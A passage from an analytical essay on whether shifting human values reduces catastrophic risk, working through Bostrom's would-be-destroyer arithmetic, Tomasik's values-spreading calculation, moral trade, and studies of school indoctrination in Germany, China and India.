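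He doesn't print a calculation, but a short one reproduces his range. Let K be the number of willing destroyers that a technology requires and N the number who exist, so that devastation follows whenever K is no larger than N. Suppose K is log-uniform from 1 up to some maximum M, which means it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. If M is at least as large as N, the chance of devastation is log₁₀(N) / log₁₀(M). Halving N lowers this to (log₁₀(N) − log₁₀(2)) / log₁₀(M). As a share of the original risk, the reduction is

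log₁₀(2) / log₁₀(N),

and M has dropped out. The same steps work for larger cuts.

| Willing destroyers at the start | Risk removed by a 50% cut | By a 90% cut | By a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 17% | 33% |

Halving a group of 8,000 would-be destroyers removes about 8% of the risk. The reduction is small because halving helps only if the technology requires more people than remain but no more than there were before, which covers few of the possibilities. Even if 99% of a million would-be destroyers changed their minds, the remaining 10,000 would still pose two-thirds of the original risk.

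These results depend heavily on the assumed spread of K. If one person is certainly enough, every entry in the table becomes zero. If K is equally likely to be any whole number up to M, halving the residual halves the risk. If 10,000 willing destroyers exist and the technology needs somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000, again on a log scale, halving the residual removes 30% of the risk. Nobody has evidence about K for technologies that don't exist yet, so the 5–10% estimate reflects that ignorance and shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

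One of Bostrom's illustrations is even less encouraging. He supposes that a technology makes it easy for an average individual to kill at least a million people, and that it may be about equally likely to let each attacker kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Killing 15% of 8 billion people would take 1,200, 120, 12, 2 or 1 attackers in these five cases. If 8,000 people are willing and able, halving their number would not prevent devastation in any of the cases, and a 99% cut, which leaves 80, would prevent it in two.

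All of this assumes that everyone in the residual will act and succeed, but each might have only a small chance of doing so. Suppose that ten people have access to a technology that any one of them could use to devastate civilization, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. With five people it is 4.9%, so halving the number nearly halves the danger. With 1,000 people the chance is above 99.9%, and halving the number leaves it above 99%. Changing motives therefore removes much more of the danger while few people have access.

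Bostrom makes a similar point about new biotechnology, which for some years may require expertise and a particular kind of laboratory. During that period, screening job applicants more closely could meaningfully reduce the risk and buy time for other defenses. He discusses this under preference modification, but screening limits what people can do and doesn't change what they want. He also notes that a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules, and that existing checks focus on access to biological materials, although information and technique are increasingly the greater worry.

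### When a few states hold the power

The prospects are better if only governments can do the damage. Bostrom imagines a version of the Cold War in which the side that struck first would survive nearly unharmed and the other would perish. This could end in war even if neither side were fanatical, since each might attack out of fear that the other was about to.

Suppose each of two rival governments counts being attacked as a loss of 100, attacking first as a loss of 20, and peace as no loss. A government that attacks first is safe from attack, so each will strike if it thinks the chance of an enemy strike is above 20%. If both come to care more about the foreigners they would kill, they might count attacking first as a loss of 50. Each would then strike only if it thought the chance of an enemy strike was above 50%. Each would also have less reason to expect a strike, because it would know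 the other had become more reluctant.

Bostrom observes that the situation would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks such a change is hard to bring about, but easier than converting almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual, because it involves two or a few governments (only nine states have nuclear weapons).

Better intentions could remove a large risk of nuclear war. President Kennedy believed that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in one. Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who study international security, think that such a war was never likely, so better intentions would have removed little risk. But nuclear war is also the danger that best fits the historical evidence about fanaticism, because governments and mass movements committed most of the worst atrocities since 1800.

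The change has to be mutual and visible. If one government secretly becomes more peaceful, its rival is as frightened as before and may still strike. The change also has to survive new leadership, since a sudden seizure of power could undo a generation of diplomacy. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, according to sources that Bostrom cites, the plotters held all three briefcases used to authorize a Soviet nuclear launch.

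### When everyone is tempted

A technology could also devastate civilization through billions of small acts, none of them malicious. Bostrom's example is global warming several times worse than the real one. To test what more altruism would achieve, he supposes that almost anyone can save a fraction of their annual income by doing something slightly harmful, and that civilization collapses if half the world does it.

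He guesses that a gain of less than 1% of income might tempt half of humanity, since most people give very little to global charity. He allows that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good, which would make the true figure higher. Suppose the figure is 1%, and a dramatic rise in altruism doubles it to 2%. A typical person earning $20,000 a year would then resist a gain of up to $400 instead of $200. If the harmful act saves $300, the extra altruism prevents the disaster. It makes no difference if the act saves $100, which people would have turned down anyway, or $1,000, which they would still accept.

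The same logarithmic reasoning gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If the gain is log-uniform between 0.1% and 100% of income, raising the limit from 1% to 2% removes 15% of the risk. That is a larger reduction than the estimate for lone destroyers, but it requires most of the world's population to become twice as willing to make sacrifices, while advertisers, religions, social movements and schools are also trying to shape their values.

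These figures leave out an indirect benefit. Bostrom says in a note that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might shift toward more cooperation and so support stronger governance. Someone who wouldn't give up $1,000 alone might vote for a law that makes everyone give it up. The world dealt successfully with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, without needing every consumer to become an altruist. A small change in motives could therefore have a large effect if it got such a law or treaty passed, but nobody has estimated how often that would happen.

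### Whether the number of destroyers is fixed

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply for the journal that published Bostrom's paper, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group of people. He argues that experiences turn people into would-be destroyers, so policymakers should ask which experiences do this. He thinks totalitarianism, by which he means both repressive regimes and the ideologies behind them, radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual.

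He names this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is a young astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labor brigade. Years later, at a secret military base, she receives a message from an alien civilization warning her to stay silent. By then she despises humanity, so she replies and invites the aliens to invade.

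The effect would create a problem for surveillance, which Bostrom considers as a defense against lone destroyers. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which growing surveillance slides into totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people, and the larger number of would-be attackers then seems to justify more surveillance. Whether surveillance would still reduce attacks depends on what share of attackers it stops and how many more it creates. If it stops 99% of attackers but makes would-be attackers ten times as common, the number who get through still falls by 90%. If it stops only 80%, with the same tenfold increase, the number doubles.

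Ćirković proposes opposing totalitarian movements and regimes, and deradicalizing people who are already in the residual or might join it. He hopes deradicalization will be easier with people whom a totalitarian regime has driven to despair, because their opposition to the regime suggests that they kept some moral sense. He presents no results from any deradicalization program. His other proposal is for researchers to map which inventions lead to which others, so that governments can anticipate a black ball and steer research away from it. He calls both proposals modest, since neither requires remaking human nature or watching everyone.

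The evidence for the Ye Wenjie effect is thin. Ćirković cites scholars of totalitarianism on its morbid side, as well as the Spanish fascist motto "Long live death!", but he counts no cases, and his main illustration is a novel. He defends the use of fiction by noting that a story by H. G. Wells inspired Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. That example shows that a novel can suggest a good idea, but a scientist then has to test it. The plot supports him only in part, since Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not a dictatorship. Among real groups, Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, where schools had been teaching peace since 1947. Hundreds of millions of people also lived through the Cultural Revolution without trying to end the world. Ćirković himself says the subject needs more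 research.

Even if he is right about the cause, the earlier arithmetic still applies. If totalitarianism creates half of the apocalyptic residual, abolishing it everywhere would remove 5–10% of the risk from lone destroyers. He does suggest, without giving a number or an argument, that even the technologies easiest to misuse would probably require some minimum number of people working together. If so, one person would rarely be enough, and shrinking the residual would achieve more. A better reason to oppose totalitarianism is its effect on who governs powerful states, where a few people's motives matter much more.

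### Changing motives or restricting power

Bostrom concludes that changing preferences could be a useful supplement but would offer very partial protection at best, short of an extreme re-engineering of human nature. He thinks only much stronger policing and global governance could protect civilization against most kinds of black ball. For example, he describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the feeds for signs of an attack. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He doesn't recommend building it, and he leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. One danger he lists is that a pernicious ideology might capture a world government and never allow an alternative, which would be a form of value lock-in.

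Bostrom suggests a less drastic restriction, in which a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs a machine of their own. Better defenses can also raise the number of attackers that a catastrophe requires. Nielsen points out that whether a given pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can respond to it, which could change. If vaccines and air filters made every attack a tenth as deadly, a catastrophe would take ten times as many attackers. Under the log-uniform assumption, that reduces the risk by the same amount as persuading 90% of would-be attackers not to attack. It would also help in many cases where one attacker would otherwise have been enough and persuasion would have to succeed with everybody.

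*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* comes to a similar ranking, although its main concern is fanatical regimes and movements. Its societal and political remedies include electoral reforms that reduce polarization, the promotion of liberal values, easier immigration for skilled people from autocracies, and cooperation between great powers. It rates none of them exceptionally high on importance, tractability and neglect combined, but adds that even a slight gain in efficiency could be valuable because governments already spend enormous sums in this area. It is less hopeful about economic support, psychotherapy, counter-radicalization programs and most other measures against the deeper causes of fanaticism.

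The essay rates measures that decide who controls powerful AI as more promising. These include restricting access to advanced chips, protecting AI systems from theft and preventing anyone from using AI to stage a coup. This ranking is a judgment, and the essay describes most of its recommendations as tentative. The ranking fits the arithmetic, because a measure that keeps a decisive technology from a dictator works no matter how many people share his values. Such measures carry their own risks. The essay acknowledges that export controls on chips may raise tension with China, which could make war more likely.

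Restricting power also depends on motives. The essay models chip controls on uranium controls, which have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Those controls worked without persuading any government to stop wanting a bomb, but they required the governments that could supply uranium to care more about keeping it out of the wrong hands than about the money or allies they could gain by selling it.

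## Promoting good values compared with preventing extinction

One way to improve the future by changing values is to make dangerous value systems rarer. Another is to spread good values among everyone else, so that a civilization that survives also does something worthwhile with its future. Money spent on changing minds can't also pay for vaccine research or arms control, so defending this second form of premise 2 requires showing that spreading good values does at least as much good as putting the same effort into preventing extinction, not just that better values would help.

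### Tomasik's calculation

In his 2013 essay *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk*, on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that even someone who badly wants humanity to survive should often spend his time winning people over to his values instead of preventing extinction. His example is a man called Bob, who wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people find this idea pointless or even dystopian. Tomasik, whose main concern is reducing suffering, doesn't share Bob's outlook. He fears that colonizing space could create astronomical amounts of suffering, and he has mixed feelings about preventing extinction at all.

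Suppose N people compete to decide what the future looks like, and U of them want utilitronium. Let P be the probability that humanity survives and colonizes space. On Bob's scale, a universe full of utilitronium is worth 1, an empty universe is worth 0, and a universe full of the other things people want is worth roughly 0. If every competitor has an equal chance of deciding, or gets an equal share of the resources, the future is worth P × U/N to Bob. If P is 40% and U/N is 1%, that is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004.

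Bob can work against extinction and raise P by X%, or win supporters and raise U by Y%. Because the formula multiplies P and U, a 1% rise in either helps him equally, so he should choose whichever he can raise by the larger percentage.

Tomasik guesses that values are much more malleable than humanity's chance of survival. He thinks an organization with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to raise the chance of survival by 0.1%, but could plausibly increase the number of utilitronium supporters by 1%, 5% or 10%. If the number of supporters grows by 5%, Bob gains 0.0002 from spreading his values, compared with 0.000004 from preventing extinction, a ratio of 50 to 1.

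The essay describes X as a reduction in extinction risk, but in the formula X is a proportional increase in P, the chance of survival. The two are equal only if P is 50%. Tomasik's lowest guess for P is 10%. At that level, cutting the 90% risk of failure by 0.1% raises P to 10.09%, a proportional increase of 0.9%, and Bob's ratio falls from 50 to about 6.

Y is large only when few people already hold the values being promoted. A movement of 5,000 people needs only 50 recruits to grow by 1%. If 50 million of 500 million competitors already wanted utilitronium, Tomasik estimates that the same organization might recruit 50,000 more, a rise of only 0.1% and no better than working on extinction. By contrast, almost everyone wants to prevent extinction for their own reasons. Tomasik counts biosecurity, controls on nuclear weapons and general efforts against violence as extinction prevention, even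 if nobody calls them that.

### Changing one input

Bob's calculation so far treats every future without utilitronium as worthless. Tomasik relaxes this by giving such a future a small value, E. Preventing extinction is then worth more, because Bob gets something from survival even if his side loses. When supporters are few, the value of preventing extinction divided by the value of spreading values is approximately

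(X/Y) × (1 + E ÷ (U/N)).

In Tomasik's example, there are 5,000 supporters among 500 million competitors, so U/N is 0.00001. E is 0.0001, which makes the bracketed term 11. He finds it easy to imagine that X/Y is 1/1,000 with so few supporters, as it would be if one organization could raise the chance of survival by 0.1% and another could double the movement to 10,000. The whole expression is then 11/1,000, so on these numbers spreading values is about 90 times as valuable as preventing extinction.

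Someone who enjoys ordinary human life might give it a higher value than Bob does. The table keeps Tomasik's other numbers and changes only E.

| Value of a future without utilitronium | Better option | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Spreading values | 91 times |
| 0.001 | Spreading values | 10 times |
| 0.01 | About equal | – |
| 0.1 | Preventing extinction | 10 times |

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that William MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of its potential, and now puts it at 5–10%. With Tomasik's other numbers, this change alone would switch the recommendation from spreading values to preventing extinction. Forethought still thinks that improving the future has notably greater scale than ensuring that there is one. A future that achieves 10% of its potential could become ten times better, while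 raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% would multiply the future's expected value by only 1.25. But this comparison of the room for improvement doesn't show how much Bob's money would achieve.

Whether the new values persist matters just as much. In a footnote, Tomasik explains that U/N is the share of supporters in the far future, which may fall back after a campaign ends. If only a tenth of Bob's 5% gain lasts, promoting his values goes from 50 times as good as preventing extinction to 5 times as good. If only a hundredth lasts, preventing extinction is twice as good. Tomasik thinks Bob's values will very likely disappear in the long run, but he sees some chance that within a few centuries a single world power will preserve its goals indefinitely, or that distant regions of space will each preserve their own. A campaign that succeeds shortly before such a lock-in could matter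 for as long as the lock-in lasts.

The algebra is simple and, apart from the ambiguity about X, sound. But every input is an intuition. Nobody has measured what it costs to win a supporter whose influence reaches the far future, or to raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.1%. A reader can get either answer with numbers that seem reasonable, so the calculation is more useful for showing what the disagreement is about than for settling it.

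It also assumes that Bob's values are worth spreading. If he has thought about ethics more carefully than 99.9% of the world's 8 billion people, about 8 million have thought about it as carefully as he has, and many of them disagree with him. Preventing extinction is a hedge against his being wrong, because people with very different values want it and because it leaves more time to find better values. The hedge is less useful to people who expect later generations to use that time badly, or who don't consider extinction the worst outcome.

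### When campaigns cancel out

Tomasik's reasoning works for almost any unusual goal. He applied it to people who want more knowledge, more life, more converts to Christianity or more cheesecake. If all of them followed his advice, they would be campaigning against one another. He considered what would happen if Bob and nine friends each gave up work on preventing extinction to promote a different value. The loss to extinction prevention would be ten times as large as if Bob alone did so, but he thought spreading values might still be 10 or 100 times as effective. This reply leaves out how the nine rival campaigns would affect Bob's own.

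Paul Christiano, who later became known for research on AI safety, argued in *Against moral advocacy* (2013) that changing society's long-term values was unlikely to be a reasonable goal for altruists. He thought success was far-fetched, but mainly argued that it wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible. He guessed that converting another 10% of the world to his values would make the future less than 1% better through its effect on later values. According to Tobias Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, the central objection is that moral advocacy is a zero-sum game, in which one group's efforts provoke opposing efforts and nothing changes overall.

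In an example from *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), Rebecca plans to donate $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to donate $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out. Both would prefer to see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

The table below shows why they might campaign anyway. Suppose groups A and B each have one budget to spend. A campaign is worth 10 to the group that runs it and −10 to the other, because it moves society away from what the other group wants. Spending a budget on a shared project, such as preventing pandemics, is worth 4 to each group. Each cell lists group A's result first, then group B's.

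| | B campaigns | B funds the shared project |
|---|---|---|
| A campaigns | 0, 0 | 14, −6 |
| A funds the shared project | −6, 14 | 8, 8 |

A and B each get 6 more by campaigning, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each ends up with 0 if both campaign but would get 8 if neither did.

Repetition can solve the problem. Suppose the groups face the same choice every year, and each funds the shared project until the other campaigns, after which both campaign forever. A group that campaigns first gets 14 that year and nothing afterward. If both keep funding the project, each gets 8 a year, which is worth more in total if the relationship has at least a 43% chance of continuing each year. This solution fails if one campaign could lock in its values for good, since the losers would never have another chance to respond. The prospect of lock-in is also why spreading values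 seems so important in Tomasik's argument.

Tomasik at first resisted Christiano's objection but later found it more persuasive. In a note at the top of his essay, he now writes that he disagrees with the essay "insofar as it encourages defection on multi-agent prisoner's dilemmas". He thinks purely self-promotional campaigns waste resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone. He still defends using logical arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, and says people should welcome this.

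The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. For example, Bob could present a thought experiment that makes utilitronium seem attractive and leave out the one that makes it seem horrifying. A fair test is whether he would offer the same help to someone who seemed likely to end up disagreeing with him.

Baumann accepts that pure promotion can be uncooperative, but he doubts that it is usually a zero-sum contest. Values are almost never exact opposites, and nobody wants to minimize total welfare. Suppose that, in the table, a campaign still gives 10 to the group that runs it but takes only 1 from the other group. If both groups campaign, each gets 9, which is better than the 8 from cooperation. So Christiano's objection is strong for gun control, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and weak for a campaign to make selfish people more generous.

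### Whether a few converts are enough

Baumann's case for advocacy relies less than Tomasik's on changing values in the far future. He argues that new altruists may do useful work in the next few decades, including work on powerful technologies, even if the general distribution of values later reverts. He also thinks a small minority could prevent much of the suffering that others would cause by accident. For example, most people care little about farm animals, yet many societies have passed basic welfare laws and require slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them. Baumann thinks such measures prevent a large fraction of the suffering that would otherwise occur, though he still considers factory farming horrific.

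Another advantage Baumann sees is that advocacy doesn't require a detailed forecast. Someone who works on the safety of one technology may have picked the wrong technology, whereas people with better values can respond to whatever happens. But the argument assumes that advocacy wins over more people than it alienates, that better values lead to better actions, and that human values will influence the future at all. The second assumption can fail even among sincere people. Baumann observes that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, although he thinks wild animals suffer a great deal there.

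Advocates also compete for attention with religions, political parties and philosophical movements. Baumann answers that the main obstacle to his own views is a shortage of people inclined to accept them. Rival campaigns are therefore less of a problem, but recruitment may slow once the most receptive people have joined. He is mildly optimistic about advocacy and unsure whether it beats direct work on technology, which he thinks could do more good in the best case but is more likely to be wasted. He suggests combining the two by trying to influence the values of the people who shape technology.

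### Widening the moral circle

Christiano's objection may be weakest against advocacy for widening the moral circle. Few people cherish a small moral circle the way they cherish their religion or family. Many haven't thought about whether a fish or a computer program could suffer, so persuading them to care takes away little they value.

The beings who would benefit from better values can't campaign for themselves. Forethought points out that much past progress against discrimination came from the victims' own protests, strikes and movements. Chickens can't organize, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future engineers might design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. If nobody else speaks for such beings, a civilization could survive, grow rich and still treat most of its members terribly.

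Supporters add that promoting good values has higher stakes than preventing extinction, because concern for all sentient beings could turn a terrible future into a good one. If the worst future is as bad as the best is good, moving from the worst to the best is worth twice as much as moving from extinction to the best. But a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in Tomasik's inputs, and any one campaign is unlikely to move the future all the way from the worst to the best.

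A more serious objection is that a campaign today may not lead to better treatment of minds that don't exist yet. Suppose the decisive moment is the creation of a very powerful AI. Designers with narrow sympathies might still build a system that learns better values than their own, and designers with wide sympathies might be selfish or careless, or lose a race to someone worse. In that case a wider moral circle would be neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome. The views of a few designers would also matter much more than the public's, yet most campaigns for animals try to reach shoppers and legislators. A campaign aimed at the designers might look manipulative and turn them against the cause.

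Tomasik's point about neglect also counts against promoting concern for animals, the most familiar version of the cause. Many people already have some concern for animals, so increasing the number who do by a given percentage takes many converts. Concern for digital minds has far fewer supporters, which is why Baumann prefers to promote neglected values like this one. But the further the moral circle expands, the more opposition it may meet. Someone who is happy to include cows may object to giving weight to insects or simple programs, especially if they would have to give something up.

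### Trading instead of converting

Moral trade can provide some of the benefits of better values without changing anyone's values. Ord defines it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider important, and both think the world is better as a result.

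Rebecca and Christopher hold opposite views on guns, but they can make a deal too because they both value Oxfam's work. The deal can work even if their budgets differ. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000 to his campaign, they could each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam and he could spend the other $9,000 as planned. The deal can also work if they disagree about the facts. If each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other, each would see the two opposing $1,000 donations as worth a net $500 to their own side. Both should still prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

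Ord points out that Victoria has to trust that Paul is keeping to his diet, which she could occasionally check, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which even Paul may not know. A market for such deals could also reward bad behavior, because someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. And a trade leaves people's values unchanged, so Paul may go back to eating meat when the deal ends. Ord suggests, following Aristotle, that acting compassionately might gradually make a person compassionate, but he offers no evidence that trades have this effect.

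If moral trade works on a large scale, it weakens Tomasik's case for recruiting. In his formula, Bob's side gets a share of the future equal to its share of the competitors. Forethought imagines a majority that wants a pleasant, familiar civilization in the Milky Way and a minority that wants to maximize total welfare. The majority could keep our galaxy and let the minority have all the other reachable ones, and both would get nearly everything they want. If trade already gives the minority 90% of what it wants, doubling its membership can gain it at most the remaining 10%.

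Coordination can sometimes help people achieve their goals even if nobody changes those goals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something that everyone values. Suppose an owner gets 1,000 units of value from a galaxy of self-simulations, and everybody gets 1 unit from each galaxy filled with what everyone values. Anyone who switches alone loses 999 units, but if all switch, each gets 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. Forethought tentatively concludes that it would help to distribute power fairly widely and to become better at coordinating.

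Groups with similar values don't always gain much by trading with each other. Two groups that each want the whole universe to worship their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Threats are a greater danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. The animal lover would then be worse off than if they had never met, and carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.

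### People who treat compromise as betrayal

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* predicts that fanatics will oppose moral trade and bargain by hostile means. Paul could trade with Victoria because his diet mattered little to him. A fanatic who accepts only total victory for his side has no such minor concerns to give up. Dividing the galaxies may not satisfy him either, because he may regard almost every way of living as immoral, including flourishing civilizations far away that will never affect him. He would then see what the other side does with its share as a loss, however large his own share.

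Ord's remedies for difficult negotiations don't help much when one side treats its goal as sacred. If no single option suits both sides, he suggests tossing a coin for the outcome or adding a side payment. A side with a sacred goal will refuse both, because it won't accept any chance of losing, or any amount of money, in return for a better result overall.

This prediction is based on how fanatics think, not on evidence from actual moral trades, and it may be too strong. Fanatical regimes do make deals when it suits them, as Hitler did with Stalin, though that pact didn't last.

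The prediction gives people who otherwise accept Christiano's objection a reason to make an exception for efforts to reduce fanaticism. Rebecca and Christopher disagree about guns, but both would gain if fewer of their neighbors thought it a sin to make a deal with the other side. For them, spreading a willingness to compromise is like the shared project in the payoff table. A fanatic would see it as another campaign against him, with some justification, because it aims to leave fewer people like him.

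## Whether governments and movements can shift a society's values

Spreading a willingness to compromise, or any other value, is worth funding only if people can do it. Premise 3 is that people can deliberately shift values in a chosen direction and that the shift lasts. In 2017, the journal *Conservation Biology* published an unusually direct debate about this between scientists who all want society to care more about nature.

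### The dispute over a "values fix"

Manfredo, Schwartz and colleagues conclude that deliberate efforts to shift a society's values are unlikely to work. They think values exist in laws, jobs, organizations and daily routines as well as in people's minds, so a campaign that persuades individuals leaves those other influences unchanged. They cite a study of 20 countries in which people in more competitive capitalist economies gave more importance to achievement and power and less to universalism. A pupil in such a country may learn at school to live in harmony with nature, then spend forty years in workplaces that reward achievement and power.

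On their account, values change when the conditions of life change, usually over generations. Settlers in the American West had to fend for themselves, so they came to prize independence and taught it to their children. Short-term shifts often wear off. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Americans put more emphasis on social order, but four years later their priorities had returned to what they were before. The values of Ingrian Finns who moved from Russia to Finland changed at first, then reverted within two years. (The migrants fit the theory awkwardly, because their conditions had changed for good.)

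All this suggests that values tend to suit people's circumstances and are hard to change. It is weaker evidence about whether campaigns can change them, since few of the cases involve a campaign, and Manfredo and his co-authors acknowledge that there is little research on deliberately changing values.

Ives and Fischer, in *The self-sabotage of conservation*, accept most of this description but reject the advice. They draw on Donella Meadows, who ranked the places to intervene in a system by how much difference each could make. Paying farmers to protect wildlife is a shallow intervention because it works within people's existing goals, while changing those goals is a deep one. If a culture of perpetual growth is a root cause of extinctions, conservationists who leave it alone are treating only the symptoms and undermining their own work.

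That argument shows why value change would be useful, but not that anyone can bring it about. Ives and Fischer say that a shortage of documented cases isn't evidence against the possibility, and that women still wouldn't be voting if social values couldn't change. They also cite studies in which people's values shifted after group deliberation or after moving to another country. They concede that migrants are responding to new surroundings, so migration doesn't show that anyone can produce that shift deliberately. Women's suffrage is a better example of a movement achieving its goal. But a law can pass before most people's values change, or because people apply an existing value, such as fairness, to a group they had excluded.

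In *Revisiting the challenge of intentional value shift*, Manfredo, Bruskotter and colleagues reply that their critics express hope but offer "no actual case studies". They agree that values are at the root of action, that better values might lay a foundation for conservation, and that Meadows's ranking is a useful guide for research. However, they think a society's values follow its behavior. A new practice becomes advantageous, then routine, and people come to value it only after that. They would therefore change rules and the flow of information, and work with the values people already have. Their original article describes a program in Kenya that let Maasai warriors earn prestige by protecting lions, as they used to do by killing them.

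Attempts to shift a society's values can have unintended results. China's one-child policy reduced births, though they might have fallen anyway. It also weakened the tradition of caring for elderly parents, because there were fewer children to do it.

This example supports half of premise 3. The policy did change a value, but not one the government was trying to weaken. And if values follow behavior, a government willing to wait a generation can try to change values by changing the rules. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. They disagree about whether anyone can steer the process, and the best evidence on that comes from cases in which somebody tried and researchers measured the result.

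### What schools have achieved

Few governments have tried harder to change their people's values than Nazi Germany. Its schools taught racial hatred throughout the curriculum, and the official handbook for the Hitler Youth devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for traces of this indoctrination in national surveys from 1996 and 2006, with 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. They classed respondents as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, about whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

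Germans born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than other respondents, among whom the share was 3.6%. Their average score across seven questions was 0.35 points higher, or about 0.3 standard deviations. They were between 6 and 15 years old when the war ended, so the difference had lasted more than half a century under governments that condemned Nazism.

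One awkward result is that men born in the 1920s, who spent more of their youth under the Nazis, weren't unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical of them volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. In support, they show that fewer men of that age survived in places with more antisemitic activity. Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat, which might explain their antisemitism instead. But an earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), found no significant link between a city's wartime destruction and antisemitism today, which makes the bombing a less likely explanation.

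China's new politics textbooks provide a cleaner test, because provinces introduced them in different years between 2004 and 2010. Each province started with a single entering class, so students one year apart at the same high school could have studied different books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates for *Curriculum and ideology*. They compared students who had used the old and new books, controlling for differences between provinces and between year groups.

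The Chinese government wanted new textbooks to improve students' views of China's political system, and they did. Students who had used them trusted officials more, saw China as more democratic and were more skeptical of free markets, with effects of around 10–20% of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the group to between the 54th and 58th percentile. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, so the textbooks don't seem to have made students more trusting overall.

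The government did not achieve two other aims. Students' sense of national identity moved slightly in the intended direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. Their concern for the environment, which the government wanted to increase, fell slightly, though this could also have been chance. Cantoni and his co-authors suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, another official priority. The results may not apply to other Chinese students, because those at Peking University are unusually good at learning from textbooks but also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government.

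*Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran, 2022) reports a randomized trial, the strongest design of the three. Adolescents in Indian schools took part in classroom discussions about gender equality for two and a half years. The program made their attitudes 0.18 standard deviations more supportive of equality, equivalent to converting 16% of regressive attitudes, and the effect was still present two years after the program ended. This is about as large as the effects in China, although the content and method were very different.

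A small shift in the average can have a larger effect at the extremes. Suppose that extremists are the 2.3% of people who lie more than two standard deviations from the average in a hostile direction. If a program moves everyone 0.18 standard deviations the other way, only 1.5% remain beyond that line, about a third fewer. That would help considerably against a mass movement but, by the earlier arithmetic, would do little about lone destroyers. The calculation also assumes that extremists move as far as everyone else, which seems optimistic. None of these studies establishes that they do.

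### Whether values moved, or only attitudes

The three studies mostly measured views on particular groups, institutions and policies. None used a questionnaire like Schwartz's, which ranks general values against one another. In China, some of the change may have come from factual beliefs. The word "election" appears twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new one knew more about village elections. A student who learns about these elections may well rate China as more democratic without changing what they want from politics. Concern for the environment is closer to a general value, and the reform didn't succeed in shifting it.

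The German survey comes closer to measuring a value. Its questions covered whether Jews should have equal rights and how respondents would feel about a Jewish neighbor or a Jew marrying into the family. People who gave one hostile answer tended to give others. Hostility that affects so many judgments and lasts fifty years is more than an opinion about one issue. But it concerns a single group, and the data don't show how respondents ranked equality or tolerance in general.

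Behavior is another check on whether values changed. In China, students who had used the new books were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds, which fits their greater skepticism about markets. Their political activity and cooperation with ethnic minorities didn't change significantly. Cantoni and his co-authors point out that these students had few opportunities to take part in politics, so we can't conclude much from the result on political activity.

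In India, Dhar and colleagues found that participants, particularly boys, reported more gender-equal behavior. But after two and a half years of discussions, participants would know which answers the program favored, so the trial also included two revealed-preference measures, which infer what people want from what they choose to do. Evidence of an effect on those measures was weak. The trial shows that a school program can produce a lasting change in what adolescents say about gender, but it is less clear how much the program changed what they want.

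### How long changes last, and what keeps them in place

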